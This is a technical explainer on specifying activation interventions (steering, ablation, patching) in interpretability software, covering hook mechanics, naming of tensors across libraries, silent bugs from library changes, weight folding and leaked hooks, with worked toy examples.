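# Designing activation intervention interfaces so that experiments state exactly what was changed

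## Activation interventions and what a complete statement of one contains

An activation intervention is a deliberate change to one or more of the values that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Researchers copy these values from one run into another, remove them, or add something to them, then compare the output with that of an unmodified baseline run. They use interventions mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Interventions provide much of that field's causal evidence, because if changing a value changes the behaviour, the value had some part in producing it. Engineers also use interventions to shift a model's behaviour without retraining it.

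Researchers change activations through software, and the programming interface determines how they name the change, how long it lasts, what else it affects and what record it leaves. Two people who both report that they "ablated layer 5" may have done quite different things.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network's weights are the numbers set by training. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, in a series of stages called layers. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.

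Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that vector. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. With r for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, these are:

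r_mid = r_in + Attention(r_in)

r_out = r_mid + MLP(r_mid)

At any depth, the residual stream is the input token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares it to a wide radio band that carries millions of nearly interference-free channels. A change at one layer stays in the sum, so it is part of every later layer's input. "The residual stream at layer 5" could mean r_in, r_mid or r_out, which are three different vectors.

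Programmers usually change an activation with a hook, a function that runs whenever the part of the model it is attached to runs. *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, describes hooks in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The hook receives the model part, its input and its output, and returns either a modified output or nothing. Attaching the hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook.

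### A toy model, and the three families of edit

Three lines of arithmetic are enough to show most of what can go wrong:

h1 = x + 1

h2 = 2·h1

y = h2 − 3

Here x is the input, h1 and h2 are activations and y is the output. With x = 2, the model computes h1 = 3 and h2 = 6, and the baseline output is y = 3.

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. Adding 2 to h1 makes it 5, and the output becomes 7. Ablation removes an activation's contribution. Setting h1 to zero gives an output of −3. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the baseline score minus the score of the intervened run, so the true effect of this ablation is 3 − (−3) = 6. The sign is a convention. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) subtract the baseline score from the intervened score, which would make the same result −6.

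Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run. In a second run with x = 4, h1 is 5. Copying that 5 into the run with x = 2 gives an output of 7, the same as steering did. The two edits give different outputs only on another input. At x = 3, steering by 2 gives 9, while the patched value still gives 7. A reader therefore cannot tell from one output number which edit produced it.

Written for an activation h at a given site, the common edits are these:

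| Edit | New value of h | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | h from a run on a source input | the source input, and the position in it |
| Zero ablation | 0 | nothing further |
| Mean ablation | average of h over a dataset | the dataset, and whether the average runs over positions too |
| Resample ablation | h from a randomly drawn input | the dataset and the random seed |
| Directional ablation | h − (u·h)u, for a direction u of length 1 | u, and how the researcher found it |
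| Steering | h + αv | the vector v and the strength α |

The kind of ablation matters even in the toy model. Over the inputs 0, 2 and 4 the average of h1 is 3, so mean ablation at x = 2 replaces 3 with 3 and has no effect at all, against 6 for zero ablation. (Published findings can shift in the same way, as a later section shows.)

The name of a technique does not fully specify the intervention, because usage varies. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, found that some papers use "activation patching" only for values copied between runs, some include ablations, and others extend it to arbitrary transformations closer to steering. They propose keeping the term for copied values. The documentation page *What is activation patching?* for the patching library graphpatch makes much the same distinction, but the library uses the two terms interchangeably. Resample ablation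 and patching are the same operation and differ only in how the source input is chosen. Adding random noise, which Geiger and colleagues list among the ablations, is arithmetically the same as steering with a random vector.

### The formal definition

To define interventions precisely, Geiger and colleagues treat a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables that each have a range of possible values and a mechanism. A mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from the values of other variables. The toy model has one mechanism per line.

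A hard intervention fixes the values of chosen variables by replacing each variable's mechanism with a constant. The rest of the model stays the same. For example, zeroing h1 replaces "x + 1" with "0" and leaves "2·h1" and "h2 − 3" unchanged. Patching is also a hard intervention, with constants that come from solving the model on the source input. A soft intervention can replace a mechanism with any new function.

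Steering needs a more general kind of intervention, because the new value depends on the old one. Geiger and colleagues introduce the interventional, a rule that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. For example, "add 2 to h1" is the rule that turns any mechanism F into F + 2. Directional ablation is also an interventional, since the part it removes from h depends on the value of h. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) mostly sets interventionals aside but acknowledges that a rigorous treatment of linear subspaces requires them.

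The distinction between hard interventions and interventionals matters because the two classes combine differently. Two hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and on the same variable the later one overrides the earlier, so zeroing h1 twice is the same as zeroing it once. Interventionals don't always behave this way. For example, steering h1 by 2 gives an output of 7 when done once and 11 when done twice. Geiger and colleagues describe an edit that flips a binary value, which restores the original model when applied twice. A reader therefore needs to know how many times a steering edit was applied as well as what it was.

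In this definition, "just like" means that nothing else changed and that the intervened model is a separate object from the original, which still exists. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can manipulate the variables of a network "with perfect precision and accuracy", as they cannot with brains or economies. That seems right about the arithmetic, but whether it holds for a given experiment depends on whether the software left everything else unchanged.

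### Where the intervention sits in the call

A run of a model is a function of three things:

y = F(weights, input; interventions)

A pure function's result depends only on its arguments, and the function has no side effects, meaning that it does nothing except return that result. If every argument is written out, including any random seed, F is pure, and anyone with the arguments can recompute y.

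In a functional interface, the programmer either passes the intervention as an argument, as in `model(x, interventions=[set_h1_to_zero])`, or builds a new model that includes it and leaves the original unchanged. In a stateful interface, the programmer attaches the intervention to the model object, for example as a hook. This is a side effect that lasts until something removes the intervention. The call for the intervened run is then `model(x)`, the same as for the baseline run.

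The PyTorch example in *Implementing activation steering* builds a steering vector by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", then has the model continue "I think dogs are" twice. The line that generates the text is identical both times, but between the two calls the code removes one hook and attaches another with the opposite sign. In the sample output, the first continuation is "the absolute best" and the second is "icky, I hate them".

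So the third argument still exists, but it is now part of the object's state. To recover it, a reader must know every relevant line that ran before the call, perhaps in another file or an earlier notebook cell. The best-known failure of this kind is a leaked hook, which is a hook left over from a previous experiment. Strictly, `model(x)` hides the weights as well, but they usually come from a named file.

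The field's mathematical notation is functional throughout. Barez and colleagues write an intervened run with the replacement inside the brackets, next to the input. Descriptions of the software tend to be stateful. In *pyvene*, which presents an intervention library, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe intervening as making "an in-place change" to activations that puts the model in a counterfactual state. The two styles differ in how much a reader has to reconstruct, but neither makes a result right or wrong by itself. The tutorial's stateful code removes each hook after use, and a functional interface may well use hooks internally.

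An intervention can also be built into the weights. Suppose the next part of the network computes W·h + b. Adding v to h gives W·(h + v) + b, which equals W·h + (b + W·v), so permanently adding W·v to the bias b has the same effect as a hook that adds v to h. *Implementing activation steering* lists this as one of its methods and notes that no extra code then runs and that one could in theory export the steered model. In the toy model, adding 2 to h1 is the same as changing the second line to h2 = 2·h1 + 4. Recording that this changed model has no hooks attached would be accurate but would not reveal the intervention.

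### What a complete statement fixes

A complete statement of an intervention lets another person repeat the change exactly. It has to fix seven things.

1. The weights, and any preprocessing of them. Software can fold part of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which preserves the output but alters some of the values in between. The author of *Implementing activation steering* found it hard to reproduce a model's original hidden states exactly in TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, and put this down to the many settings that are tricky to get right.

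2. The input and its tokenization. "Love" and "Hate" may split into different numbers of tokens, in which case their activations have different shapes and the subtraction needs a rule. The tutorial suggests using the last token only. In a batch, where shorter texts get filler tokens to equalise their lengths, that rule works only if the filler goes on the left.

3. The site: which layer, which tensor within it, and which of its dimensions.

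4. The positions and generation steps. Ordinary words are treacherous here. In one example Wu and colleagues call "language" in "The language of Spain is" the second token; in the next example they call the same word the first token, apparently counting from zero. As for steps, a hook fires each time its part of the model runs, and a model that writes ten tokens runs that part repeatedly. A steering vector might act on the prompt, on each new token or on both.

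5. The edit and its source values. This means the formula, the strength, and either the vector itself or everything needed to compute it again.

6. The order, where several edits meet. Zeroing h1 and then adding 2 gives an output of 1; adding 2 and then zeroing gives −3.

7. The software versions. Lan and colleagues, who want outside auditors for interpretability studies, have their auditors pin the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code commit and evaluation set, so that "any divergence is meaningful rather than accidental".

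Lan and colleagues also propose a reporting standard that covers intervention operators, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code, in a structured form from which an auditor can recompute the statistics. The standard is a proposal in a position paper, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. It covers the experimental setup well, but it describes the edit itself only as "intervention operators", a phrase that would have to be expanded into roughly items 3 to 6 above.

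A good short description can specify most of an intervention. In a figure caption, Wu and colleagues explain that they prompted the model TinyStories-33M with "Once upon a time there was a" and added the word embedding for "happy" or "sad" to the MLP output of every layer at each decoding step, with a coefficient of 0.3 and greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token). This specifies the model, input, site, edit and strength, but not the library version. It also leaves the first decoding step unclear. A model normally processes the whole prompt at once in that step, so the vector could be added at every prompt position or only at the last. Readers have to check the code printed with the caption to find out which.

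Completeness in this sense does not guarantee that the finding is sound. Lan and colleagues describe a fictional audit of a medical model in which the study passes every check on its artefacts, its prompts and the reproduction of its plots. The study still fails because it measured success by the probability of one label, and several components that seemed important no longer do under a better measure.

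### The code, the record and the run

In any experiment, the code as written, the record of what the researchers did, and the computation that took place can differ. For example, suppose a PyTorch hook on h1 computes h1 + 2, but its author forgets to return the new value. PyTorch keeps the old output when a hook returns nothing, so the edit has no effect. Someone skimming the code sees a steering edit, and the paper reports steering by 2, but the model computed the baseline value, 3. The researcher might well conclude that h1 does not matter.

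Registering experimental designs in advance makes it easier to count the procedures a write-up leaves out. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a check of whether its own write-up stated the procedure for each registered design. Although the team took unusual care, the first count found procedures for only 10 of 44 designs. After repairs, the register accounted for all 47 designs it then contained: 25 in the methods appendix, 18 in companion documents, 2 as infrastructure and 2 as registered but never run. Barez and colleagues complain more generally that interpretability papers often underreport reproducibility.

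An audit of that kind compares only documents. It would not catch the hook with the missing return line, because the plan, the write-up and the author's intention would all agree. Catching it requires a measurement from the run, such as the value of h1 before and after the edit. That value would change from 3 to 5 if the steering worked and stay at 3 if it did not.

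## Naming the place: which tensor the interface reaches

Before an interface can change an activation, it has to find the tensor that a name refers to. A wrong name often raises an error, which takes the researcher a few minutes to fix. But it can also match a different tensor with a plausible shape, and then the experiment finishes normally and gives a result for the wrong tensor.

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, each a piece of the network with a forward function that turns its input into its output. A module path identifies one module in the tree. For example, `model.model.layers[5]` is the sixth layer, because counting starts at zero. A hook runs when a tensor enters or leaves its module (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023), so a path lets the researcher reach only that module's input and output, not the tensors computed in between.

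The paths usually come from transformers, Hugging Face's library of model implementations, and they differ by architecture. For example, GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h` and LLaMA's are under `model.model.layers` (Dumas 2025, *nnterp*). Code written for one stops with an error on the other, so the problem is easy to notice.

### Values that no module returns

In a simplified transformer layer with one number in place of each vector and no normalisation, the residual stream enters as r_in = 10 and attention adds 2, so r_mid = 12. The MLP adds half of what it receives, which is 6, so r_out = 18. In a typical Hugging Face layer, the attention module returns the 2, the MLP module returns the 6, and the layer returns the 18. No module returns the 12, because it is computed by an addition inside the layer's forward function.

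A hook can still read the value of r_mid, 12, because it is the input to the next module, the MLP. Editing it there changes only what the MLP receives, because r_mid also goes straight into the sum that makes r_out. Zeroing the MLP's input gives r_out = 12 + 0 = 12, whereas zeroing r_mid itself gives 0. To get the second result with plain hooks, a researcher would have to change the value everywhere the code uses it, including in the sum, which is a plus sign in the code and not a module that a hook can attach to.

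Hooks can reach some values only because of how the code happens to be divided into modules. Many recent MLPs multiply two vectors together partway through. In Hugging Face's LLaMA, the product is the input of a module called `down_proj` and is used nowhere else, so a hook on that input works. GPT-2 computes its queries, keys and values (the three vectors that attention works with) in one joint projection, so a hook on the projection's output receives a single tensor three times as wide as the residual stream, and the site is a slice of that tensor.

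Attention probabilities, the weights each position gives to earlier ones, are harder to reach because they are an intermediate variable in the attention code, and the faster attention implementations do not expose them. Dumas' library, nnterp, has to switch the model to the slower "eager" implementation to access them.

### How the libraries extend the names

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes the most direct remedy, which is to put a module at every point a researcher might want to name. These modules, called hook points, return their input unchanged, so they do nothing until a researcher attaches a function to one. The older TransformerLens class, HookedTransformer, reimplements each architecture with hook points built in, so r_mid is named `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` on every model. But someone has to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and TransformerLens now describes any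 divergence from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs". Version 3 therefore introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face model and uses an adapter for each architecture to map its parts onto uniform names.

nnterp is a thin layer over another library, nnsight, in which a researcher writes ordinary Python against a model's internal values (a later section covers how nnsight runs that code). nnterp renames modules so that `h` and `model.layers` both become `layers`, and adds accessors such as `model.layers_output[5]` for reading and setting a value. For attention probabilities it uses nnsight's `source` feature, which reaches variables inside a forward function. Dumas warns that this depends heavily on the implementation: if Hugging Face renames the variable, the access may break.

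graphpatch compiles the model into a graph in which every tensor operation has a name. Its documentation uses a small test module that returns `linear(x)` and `linear(x + 1)`. The sum `x + 1` becomes a node called `add`, which a researcher can patch like any other. The module `linear` runs twice in one pass, so a plain hook on it would fire twice, but graphpatch gives each call its own name and the researcher can steer one and zero the other.

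The automatic names have weaknesses. The first of those two calls is named `linear` in one place in the graphpatch documentation and `linear_0` in graphpatch's *Notes on compilation*, presumably because the naming rule changed between versions. When graphpatch fails to compile a module, it silently falls back to a wrapper that exposes only inputs, outputs and stored parameters, unless the user sets an option to raise an error instead.

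| Interface | Residual stream after layer 5 | What else a name can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hooks | output of `model.transformer.h[5]` or `model.model.layers[5]` | module inputs and outputs |
| HookedTransformer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | every value given a hook point |
| TransformerBridge | `blocks.5.hook_out` | hook points that the adapter defines |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | attention and MLP inputs and outputs; attention probabilities on some models |
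| nnsight | the Hugging Face path plus `.output` | variables inside a forward function |
| graphpatch | the layer's `output` node, plus `sub_0` if that output is a tuple | every tensor operation in a compiled module |

Uniform names can lead researchers to wrongly assume uniform meanings, as the aliases in TransformerLens show. An alias is an old name that leads to a new hook point. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`. In the example layer above, `hook_resid_mid` is 12 and `hook_attn_out` is 2. Zeroing the first makes r_out 0, while zeroing the second leaves r_mid at 10 and makes r_out 15. The list cannot be right about both, and a shape check would not show which is meant because the two tensors have the same shape. A researcher can instead check whether the tensor at `attn.hook_out`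 equals `ln2.hook_in`, the input of the second normalisation, which is r_mid.

The documentation is also inconsistent about when the old names exist. According to the migration guide, they work on any bridge, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* states that they register only after the researcher switches on a compatibility mode. In that mode, the tensor that some names refer to also depends on the architecture. `hook_attn_in` normally reads the residual stream before normalisation, but on OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which place their normalisation elsewhere, it reads the stream after attention. Blocks also differ within hybrid models, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* has methods that list what each block contains, which researchers can use instead of assuming that block 0 is typical.

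### When the layers stopped returning tuples

For a long time, a layer in Hugging Face's LLaMA returned a tuple containing the tensor of hidden states, followed by any extras such as attention weights. Hook code therefore began with `output[0]`. The habit was natural because the output of a whole model also accepts tuple-style indexing, which is still correct there, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* explains.

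Dumas reports that Qwen and Llama layers return a tensor instead of a tuple from transformers 4.54 on, and that this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". The bugs were silent because `output[0]` is valid Python for both types. It returns the first item of a tuple, but on a tensor it returns the first slice along the first dimension, which is the batch. So code that used to get the hidden states of every prompt now gets only those of the first prompt.

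Suppose a researcher ablates a layer on a batch of four prompts by setting `output[0][:] = 0` in a hook, and the true effect is 8 on each prompt. In the old version, this zeroes the layer's output for all four prompts, so the average measured effect is 8. In the new version, it zeroes the output for only the first prompt, so the measured effects are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 2. The code runs without an error and the effect has the right sign, but the layer appears much less important than it is.

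The error also grows with the batch size. The same ablation averages 0.25 with 32 prompts but gives the correct answer, 8, with a single prompt. A quick trial on one example would therefore miss the error. Changing the batch size is an easy way to test for it, because the average over the same set of prompts should stay the same, up to rounding.

Small differences in coding style determine whether a line fails visibly. In the table below, `h` is `output[0]`, and the batch has 4 prompts of 10 tokens each, with 768 numbers per token. `h` has shape 4 × 10 × 768 under the old version and 10 × 768 under the new one.

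| Line in the hook | What it did before | What it does now | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h[:] = 0` | zeroes every prompt | zeroes the first prompt | silent |
| `h[2] = 0` | zeroes the third prompt | zeroes the third token of the first prompt | silent |
| `h[:, -1] = 0` | zeroes the last token of every prompt | zeroes the last of the 768 numbers at every token of the first prompt | silent |
| `h[:, -1, :] = 0` | zeroes the last token of every prompt | asks for three dimensions where there are two | error |
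| `h[:] = saved`, with `saved` from an older run | patches every prompt | tries to fit 4 × 10 × 768 into 10 × 768 | error |
| `return (h + v,)` | steers every prompt | passes a tuple to code that expects a tensor | error |

The third and fourth lines used to be equivalent. They differ only by a trailing colon, which looks redundant but now determines whether the researcher discovers the mistake. Patching is safe only if the activations were saved before the upgrade. If the researcher collects them again with the same faulty line, source and target are both 10 × 768 and the copy runs without an error.

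The last line of the table has a documented counterpart in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, which includes an example that replaces the Llama layer with its own version. That layer still returned a tuple, and the model stopped with the message that a tuple "has no attribute 'contiguous'". sbhavani (2026) fixed this in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, which dates the change to 4.57, while Dumas dates it to 4.54. sbhavani tested on 4.57.3 and may simply have encountered the problem there, but anyone reconstructing an old experiment should check the installed code rather than rely on either number.

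A careful user probably could not have foreseen this change from the release notes. Hugging Face's *transformers 4.54.0* describes a refactor that moved the handling of options like `output_attentions` and `output_hidden_states` out of the models' forward functions. That would explain why a layer no longer needed to return a tuple with room for extras, though the notes do not make the connection. None of the six items under "Breaking changes" concerns what a layer returns. The library's maintainers consider a layer's return value an internal detail. Interpretability researchers work on these details, so they depend on behaviour that nobody has promised to keep, in a library that had reached version 5.22.0 by the end of October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

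Dumas names no affected paper and gives no count, so the number of published results that contain the error is unknown. The other interfaces would have behaved differently. nnterp's accessors return the tensor whether or not the layer wraps it in a tuple. graphpatch requires an explicit step into a tuple, written `output|sub_0`, and raises an exception if a path does not exist, so the same change should have produced an immediate error.

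### When the same name holds different numbers

TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights when it loads them, so even when a name refers to the right tensor in the right layer, the tensor may hold different values than in the original model. The rewriting makes the model's parts easier to interpret and preserves its predictions up to rounding, but it can change the effect of an intervention.

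Folding is the clearest case. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its size, then multiplies by learned weights w and adds a learned bias b. A linear map with weights W and bias c follows. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* gives the formulas for moving w and b into that map:

W_eff = w · W

c_eff = c + b · W

Suppose the normalised value is 2, w = 3, b = 1, W = 5 and c = 0. Without folding, the normalisation module returns 2·3 + 1 = 7, and the linear map turns that into 35. With folding, the module returns 2, and the linear map computes 2·15 + 5, which is also 35. Zeroing the module's output gives 0 in the unfolded model and 5 in the folded one. Adding 1 to the module's output instead gives 40 in the unfolded model and 50 in the folded one. The library's description of folding as computationally equivalent is therefore correct for the baseline run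 but not for these interventions, though a reader could easily take it to cover both.

TransformerLens treats the value biases in attention similarly. Because a head's attention probabilities sum to 1, its value bias adds the same constant to the layer's output for every input. The library moves these constants into one bias for the whole layer. Zeroing a head then leaves its constant in place, whereas without this step it would remove the constant too.

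Centring removes the mean from every vector that a component writes to the residual stream. In models with layer normalisation, this changes nothing downstream, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. This does not hold for LLaMA and Qwen, which use RMS normalisation and so do not subtract the mean. Even with layer normalisation, centring changes the effect of some edits. For example, it turns a stream vector of (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3). Adding a fixed steering vector has the same effect on either, but the length of the stream vector drops from about 6.4 to 3.7, so an edit scaled to that length shrinks too. Directional ablation also removes a different amount, because the part of h that lies along u has changed.

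The library can also centre the final map from the stream to the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. This shifts all the logits in a run by the same amount. Because the shift can differ between the baseline and the intervened run, centring may change an effect measured on one token's logit, but not an effect measured as the difference between two tokens' logits.

HookedTransformer applied folding and centring by default. TransformerBridge applies neither until the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which the migration guide describes as the biggest behavioural change in version 3. A researcher who wants the old names with the original weights has to pass `no_processing=True` to that call. Otherwise, the call rewrites the weights in place, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. The documentation also warns against calling it twice. For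 mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises skipping the processing because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. On the Mixtral model at half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

### A residual stream in two pieces

Software built for speed may not store the residual stream as one tensor. vLLM, a widely used engine for generating text, keeps the latest hidden state and the accumulated residual in separate tensors, and the full residual stream is their sum. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers reasoning models in vLLM to spend less effort rechecking their answers by adding a fixed direction at paragraph breaks, so its hook has to edit that sum.

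In the layer from before, the hidden state would be the MLP's 6 and the residual the other 12. Suppose a hook edits the hidden state alone. Adding 3 makes the sum 21, exactly as if the hook had added 3 to the whole stream, so ordinary steering comes out right by accident. Setting the hidden state to zero leaves 12 in the stream, where a true ablation leaves 0. Vitenko's own edit would also go wrong. Its formula is

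h′ = h + α‖h‖N

where N is a direction of length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation. At α = 1 with N pointing the same way as h, the stream should go from 18 to 36. With the length taken from the hidden state alone, it would go to 24. A researcher would see a weaker effect and probably blame the strength setting.

Vitenko also states that in mixture-of-experts layers, the edit comes after the layer combines its experts' outputs. A hook on a single expert would have changed only part of the layer's contribution, and only for the tokens routed to that expert.

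### Counting positions

The researcher has to specify token positions as well as the tensor. Padding tokens in a batch can shift these positions, and so can the beginning-of-sequence token that many models use. HookedTransformer adds that token by default when the input is a string but not when it is a list of tokens, so the same token can be at position 3 in one run and position 2 in another.

Consider two prompts, A B C and D E, with the start marker added:

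| Padding side | First prompt | Second prompt | Position 1 | Position −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | start, A, B, C | start, D, E, filler | A and D | C and filler |
| Left | start, A, B, C | filler, start, D, E | A and start | C and E |

Editing the last token at index −1 requires left padding, but left padding misaligns positions counted from the front, so neither padding side suits both kinds of edit. HookedTransformer pads on the right by default, while nnterp's *Documentation* notes that its function for next-token probabilities assumes left padding. A researcher who moves an experiment between the two libraries and keeps the index −1 may patch a padding token by mistake. nnterp's `steer` function takes separate arguments for token positions and for prompts in the batch, which makes clear which of the two an index refers to, but if the caller omits the positions, it steers all of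 them, including padding.

A careful paper may need two conventions for counting tokens. Vitenko counts from zero when listing the tokens the direction came from, and from one when stating when steering may begin. Vitenko states both conventions and names the starting token, so a reader can follow them. Steering applies at any generated token whose text contains at least two line breaks, as long as the token comes after a set delay and before the model finishes reasoning. Because this rule doesn't rely on fixed positions, it carries over to prompts of any length.

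### What a test at loading time can catch

nnterp runs a set of checks each time it loads a model. Dumas lists four: module outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities sum to 1, interventions change the model's output, and skipping layers preserves causality. These checks caught the tuple change on the day of the release, according to Dumas.

The shape check would have caught that bug, because a layer's output should have the dimensions batch, sequence and hidden size, and the tensor had lost its batch dimension. The check that interventions have an effect would have passed, since ablating one prompt in four does change the output. But a shape check cannot distinguish between r_in, r_mid, r_out and the attention output, because all four have the same dimensions. TransformerLens also tests its hook shapes across several models, but such a test would not detect a problem like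 the doubtful alias for `hook_resid_mid`.

Dumas calls the tests sanity checks, not formal guarantees, and nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* describes specific gaps. A model might transform its attention probabilities again after the point where nnterp reads them, so an edit there could differ from an edit to the values the model finally uses. The library can print the surrounding source code so the researcher can check. It also warns when nobody has run the tests for the installed versions of nnsight and transformers. Some tests do not run if the researcher delays loading the model's weights, and nnterp delays loading automatically for models on a remote server, which tend to be too large to inspect locally.

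The tests also cover only nnterp's own accessors. The original module names remain available, so a researcher who writes `model.layers[5].output[0]` gets whatever the installed version of transformers returns, even though the model has passed every check.

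## Hooks that stay attached to the model

A PyTorch hook stays on its module until code removes it or the program ends. This also affects code that doesn't attach hooks directly, because most interpretability frameworks are built on PyTorch's hooks (Poupart, 2025, *TDHook*).

### From registration to removal

Suppose the first line of the toy model, h1 = x + 1, is a PyTorch module called `layer1`, and the function `add_two` returns that module's output plus 2. With x = 2, a forward hook goes through four steps:

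1. `handle = layer1.register_forward_hook(add_two)` stores the function in a dictionary on the module, called `_forward_hooks`. The function does not run yet.
2. `model(2)` calls `layer1`. PyTorch runs the module's own forward function, which returns 3, and then calls the hook with the module, its inputs and the 3.
3. The hook returns 5, so PyTorch passes on 5 instead of 3 and the model outputs 7. A second hook on the same module would receive the 5.
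4. `handle.remove()` deletes the dictionary entry, and the next `model(2)` outputs 3.

A worked example in PyTorch's documentation calls `m(x)` four times on the same small linear module, changing only the hooks between calls. Without hooks, the first number of the output is −0.5059. A hook that adds 1 to the module's input changes it to −0.5752. Adding a second hook, which adds the module's input to its output, changes it to −1.0980, and removing both hooks restores −0.5059. The second hook's effect depends on the first, because it adds the input that the first hook has already changed. On its own, the second hook would have given about −2.03.

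If a researcher attaches `add_two` on Monday and forgets it, `model(2)` will return 7 for the rest of that session. After a restart on Tuesday, the same notebook cell returns 3, because the hook existed only in memory. The weights, the input and the line of code are the same in both runs, so they do not determine the output on their own.

Saving the model does not preserve the hook either. PyTorch's source code shows that `state_dict`, the usual format for saved weights, contains parameters and some buffers but no hooks. A colleague who loads the file gets 3 and cannot reproduce the 7. Loading the file back into the hooked model replaces the weights but does not remove the hook. Copying the whole model object with `copy.deepcopy` copies the hooks too, and the original handle removes the hook only from the original model, so a copy is free of hooks only if the researcher made it before attaching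 any.

Hooks can also fail to run. PyTorch runs them when code calls the module, as in `layer1(2)`. Calling `layer1.forward(2)` runs the module's own computation but "silently ignores" the hooks, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.hook_points*. An ablation in a skipped hook would appear to have no effect.

### What a leaked hook does to a measurement

Suppose `add_two` is still attached when the researcher starts a new experiment that zeroes h1 at x = 2. The baseline run gives 7 instead of 3. The zeroing hook runs after the leaked hook and overwrites its result, so the ablated run gives the correct value, −3. The measured effect is therefore 7 − (−3) = 10 instead of 3 − (−3) = 6.

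The size of the error depends on the experiment:

| Edit to h1 | Effect in the clean model | Effect with the leaked hook |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 3 − (−3) = 6 | 7 − (−3) = 10 |
| Add 2 | 3 − 7 = −4 | 7 − 11 = −4 |
| Patch in the value from x = 4, saved before the leak | 3 − 7 = −4 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| Patch in the value from x = 4, saved during the leak | 3 − 7 = −4 | 7 − 11 = −4 |

In the third row, the researcher would conclude that h1 has no influence on the output. In the second and fourth rows, both outputs are wrong but the effect is correct, because the toy model is linear, so the leaked 2 shifts both runs equally and the subtraction removes it. In a real network, the same shift at two different activations can change the output by quite different amounts, so it may not cancel. A plausible effect size also doesn't show that the baseline was clean.

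Fixing a mistake can also leave an old hook attached. Suppose the researcher meant to add 2 to h1 but wrote a hook that subtracts 2. They then write a correct hook and attach it without removing the old one. The two hooks cancel, so the output is 3, the same as with no hooks, and the steering vector seems not to work. If a cell attaches a correct hook and never removes it, running the cell three times gives outputs of 7, 11 and then 15.

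### The tools in TransformerLens

According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*, the "main footgun" of PyTorch hooks is that "hooks are GLOBAL state". Its example is a fixed hook added on top of a broken one that is still attached.

"Global" here means that the hook outlives the call and affects any code that uses the same model object. PyTorch also has hooks that are global in a stronger sense, because they fire for every module in the program. Loading a fresh model doesn't remove those, because they aren't stored on the model. According to a warning in the documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, they are only for debugging and profiling.

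TransformerLens provides three ways to remove hooks. The first is `run_with_hooks`, which takes the input and a list of hooks, attaches the hooks, runs the model once and removes them. A call that ablates one attention head therefore shows both the hook point, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`, and the function that does the zeroing there. The second is a context manager, a Python construct that runs clean-up code when an indented block ends. Hooks passed to `with model.hooks(...)` stay attached for every run inside the block and are removed when it ends. The third is `reset_hooks`, which removes hooks from the whole model. The developers advise using it liberally.

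`run_with_hooks` takes the intervention as an argument, as a functional interface would, but it also runs any hooks already on the model, and those do not appear in the call. If `add_two` has leaked, a call that steers h1 by another 2 gives 11 instead of the 7 a reader would expect from reading it.

The clean-up tools also leave some hooks in place:

- Hooks that a researcher adds with `add_hook`, outside `run_with_hooks` and outside a `with` block, stay until a reset. The documentation labels them "temporary", which means only that a reset will remove them. `add_hook` does not return a usable handle, so the researcher can't use one to remove a single faulty hook.
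- Permanent hooks, added with `is_permanent=True`, survive an ordinary reset. Only a reset with `including_permanent=True` removes them.
- On an individual hook point, `remove_hooks` removes only forward hooks by default. The model-wide `reset_hooks` covers both directions.
- A hook point can store data between runs in what the library calls a context. `reset_hooks` clears this storage by default, but `run_with_hooks` does not, so a hook that keeps a running average there may start its next experiment with the old one.

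A backward hook reads or edits gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each activation. The backward pass computes them after the forward run, so the hook has to stay attached after `run_with_hooks` returns. For this case, the developers tell researchers in the documentation to pass `reset_hooks_end=False`. That setting applies to every hook in the call. If the call also ablates a head, the ablation stays attached during the next baseline run unless the researcher resets the model first. Running both passes inside one `with model.hooks(...)` block avoids the problem.

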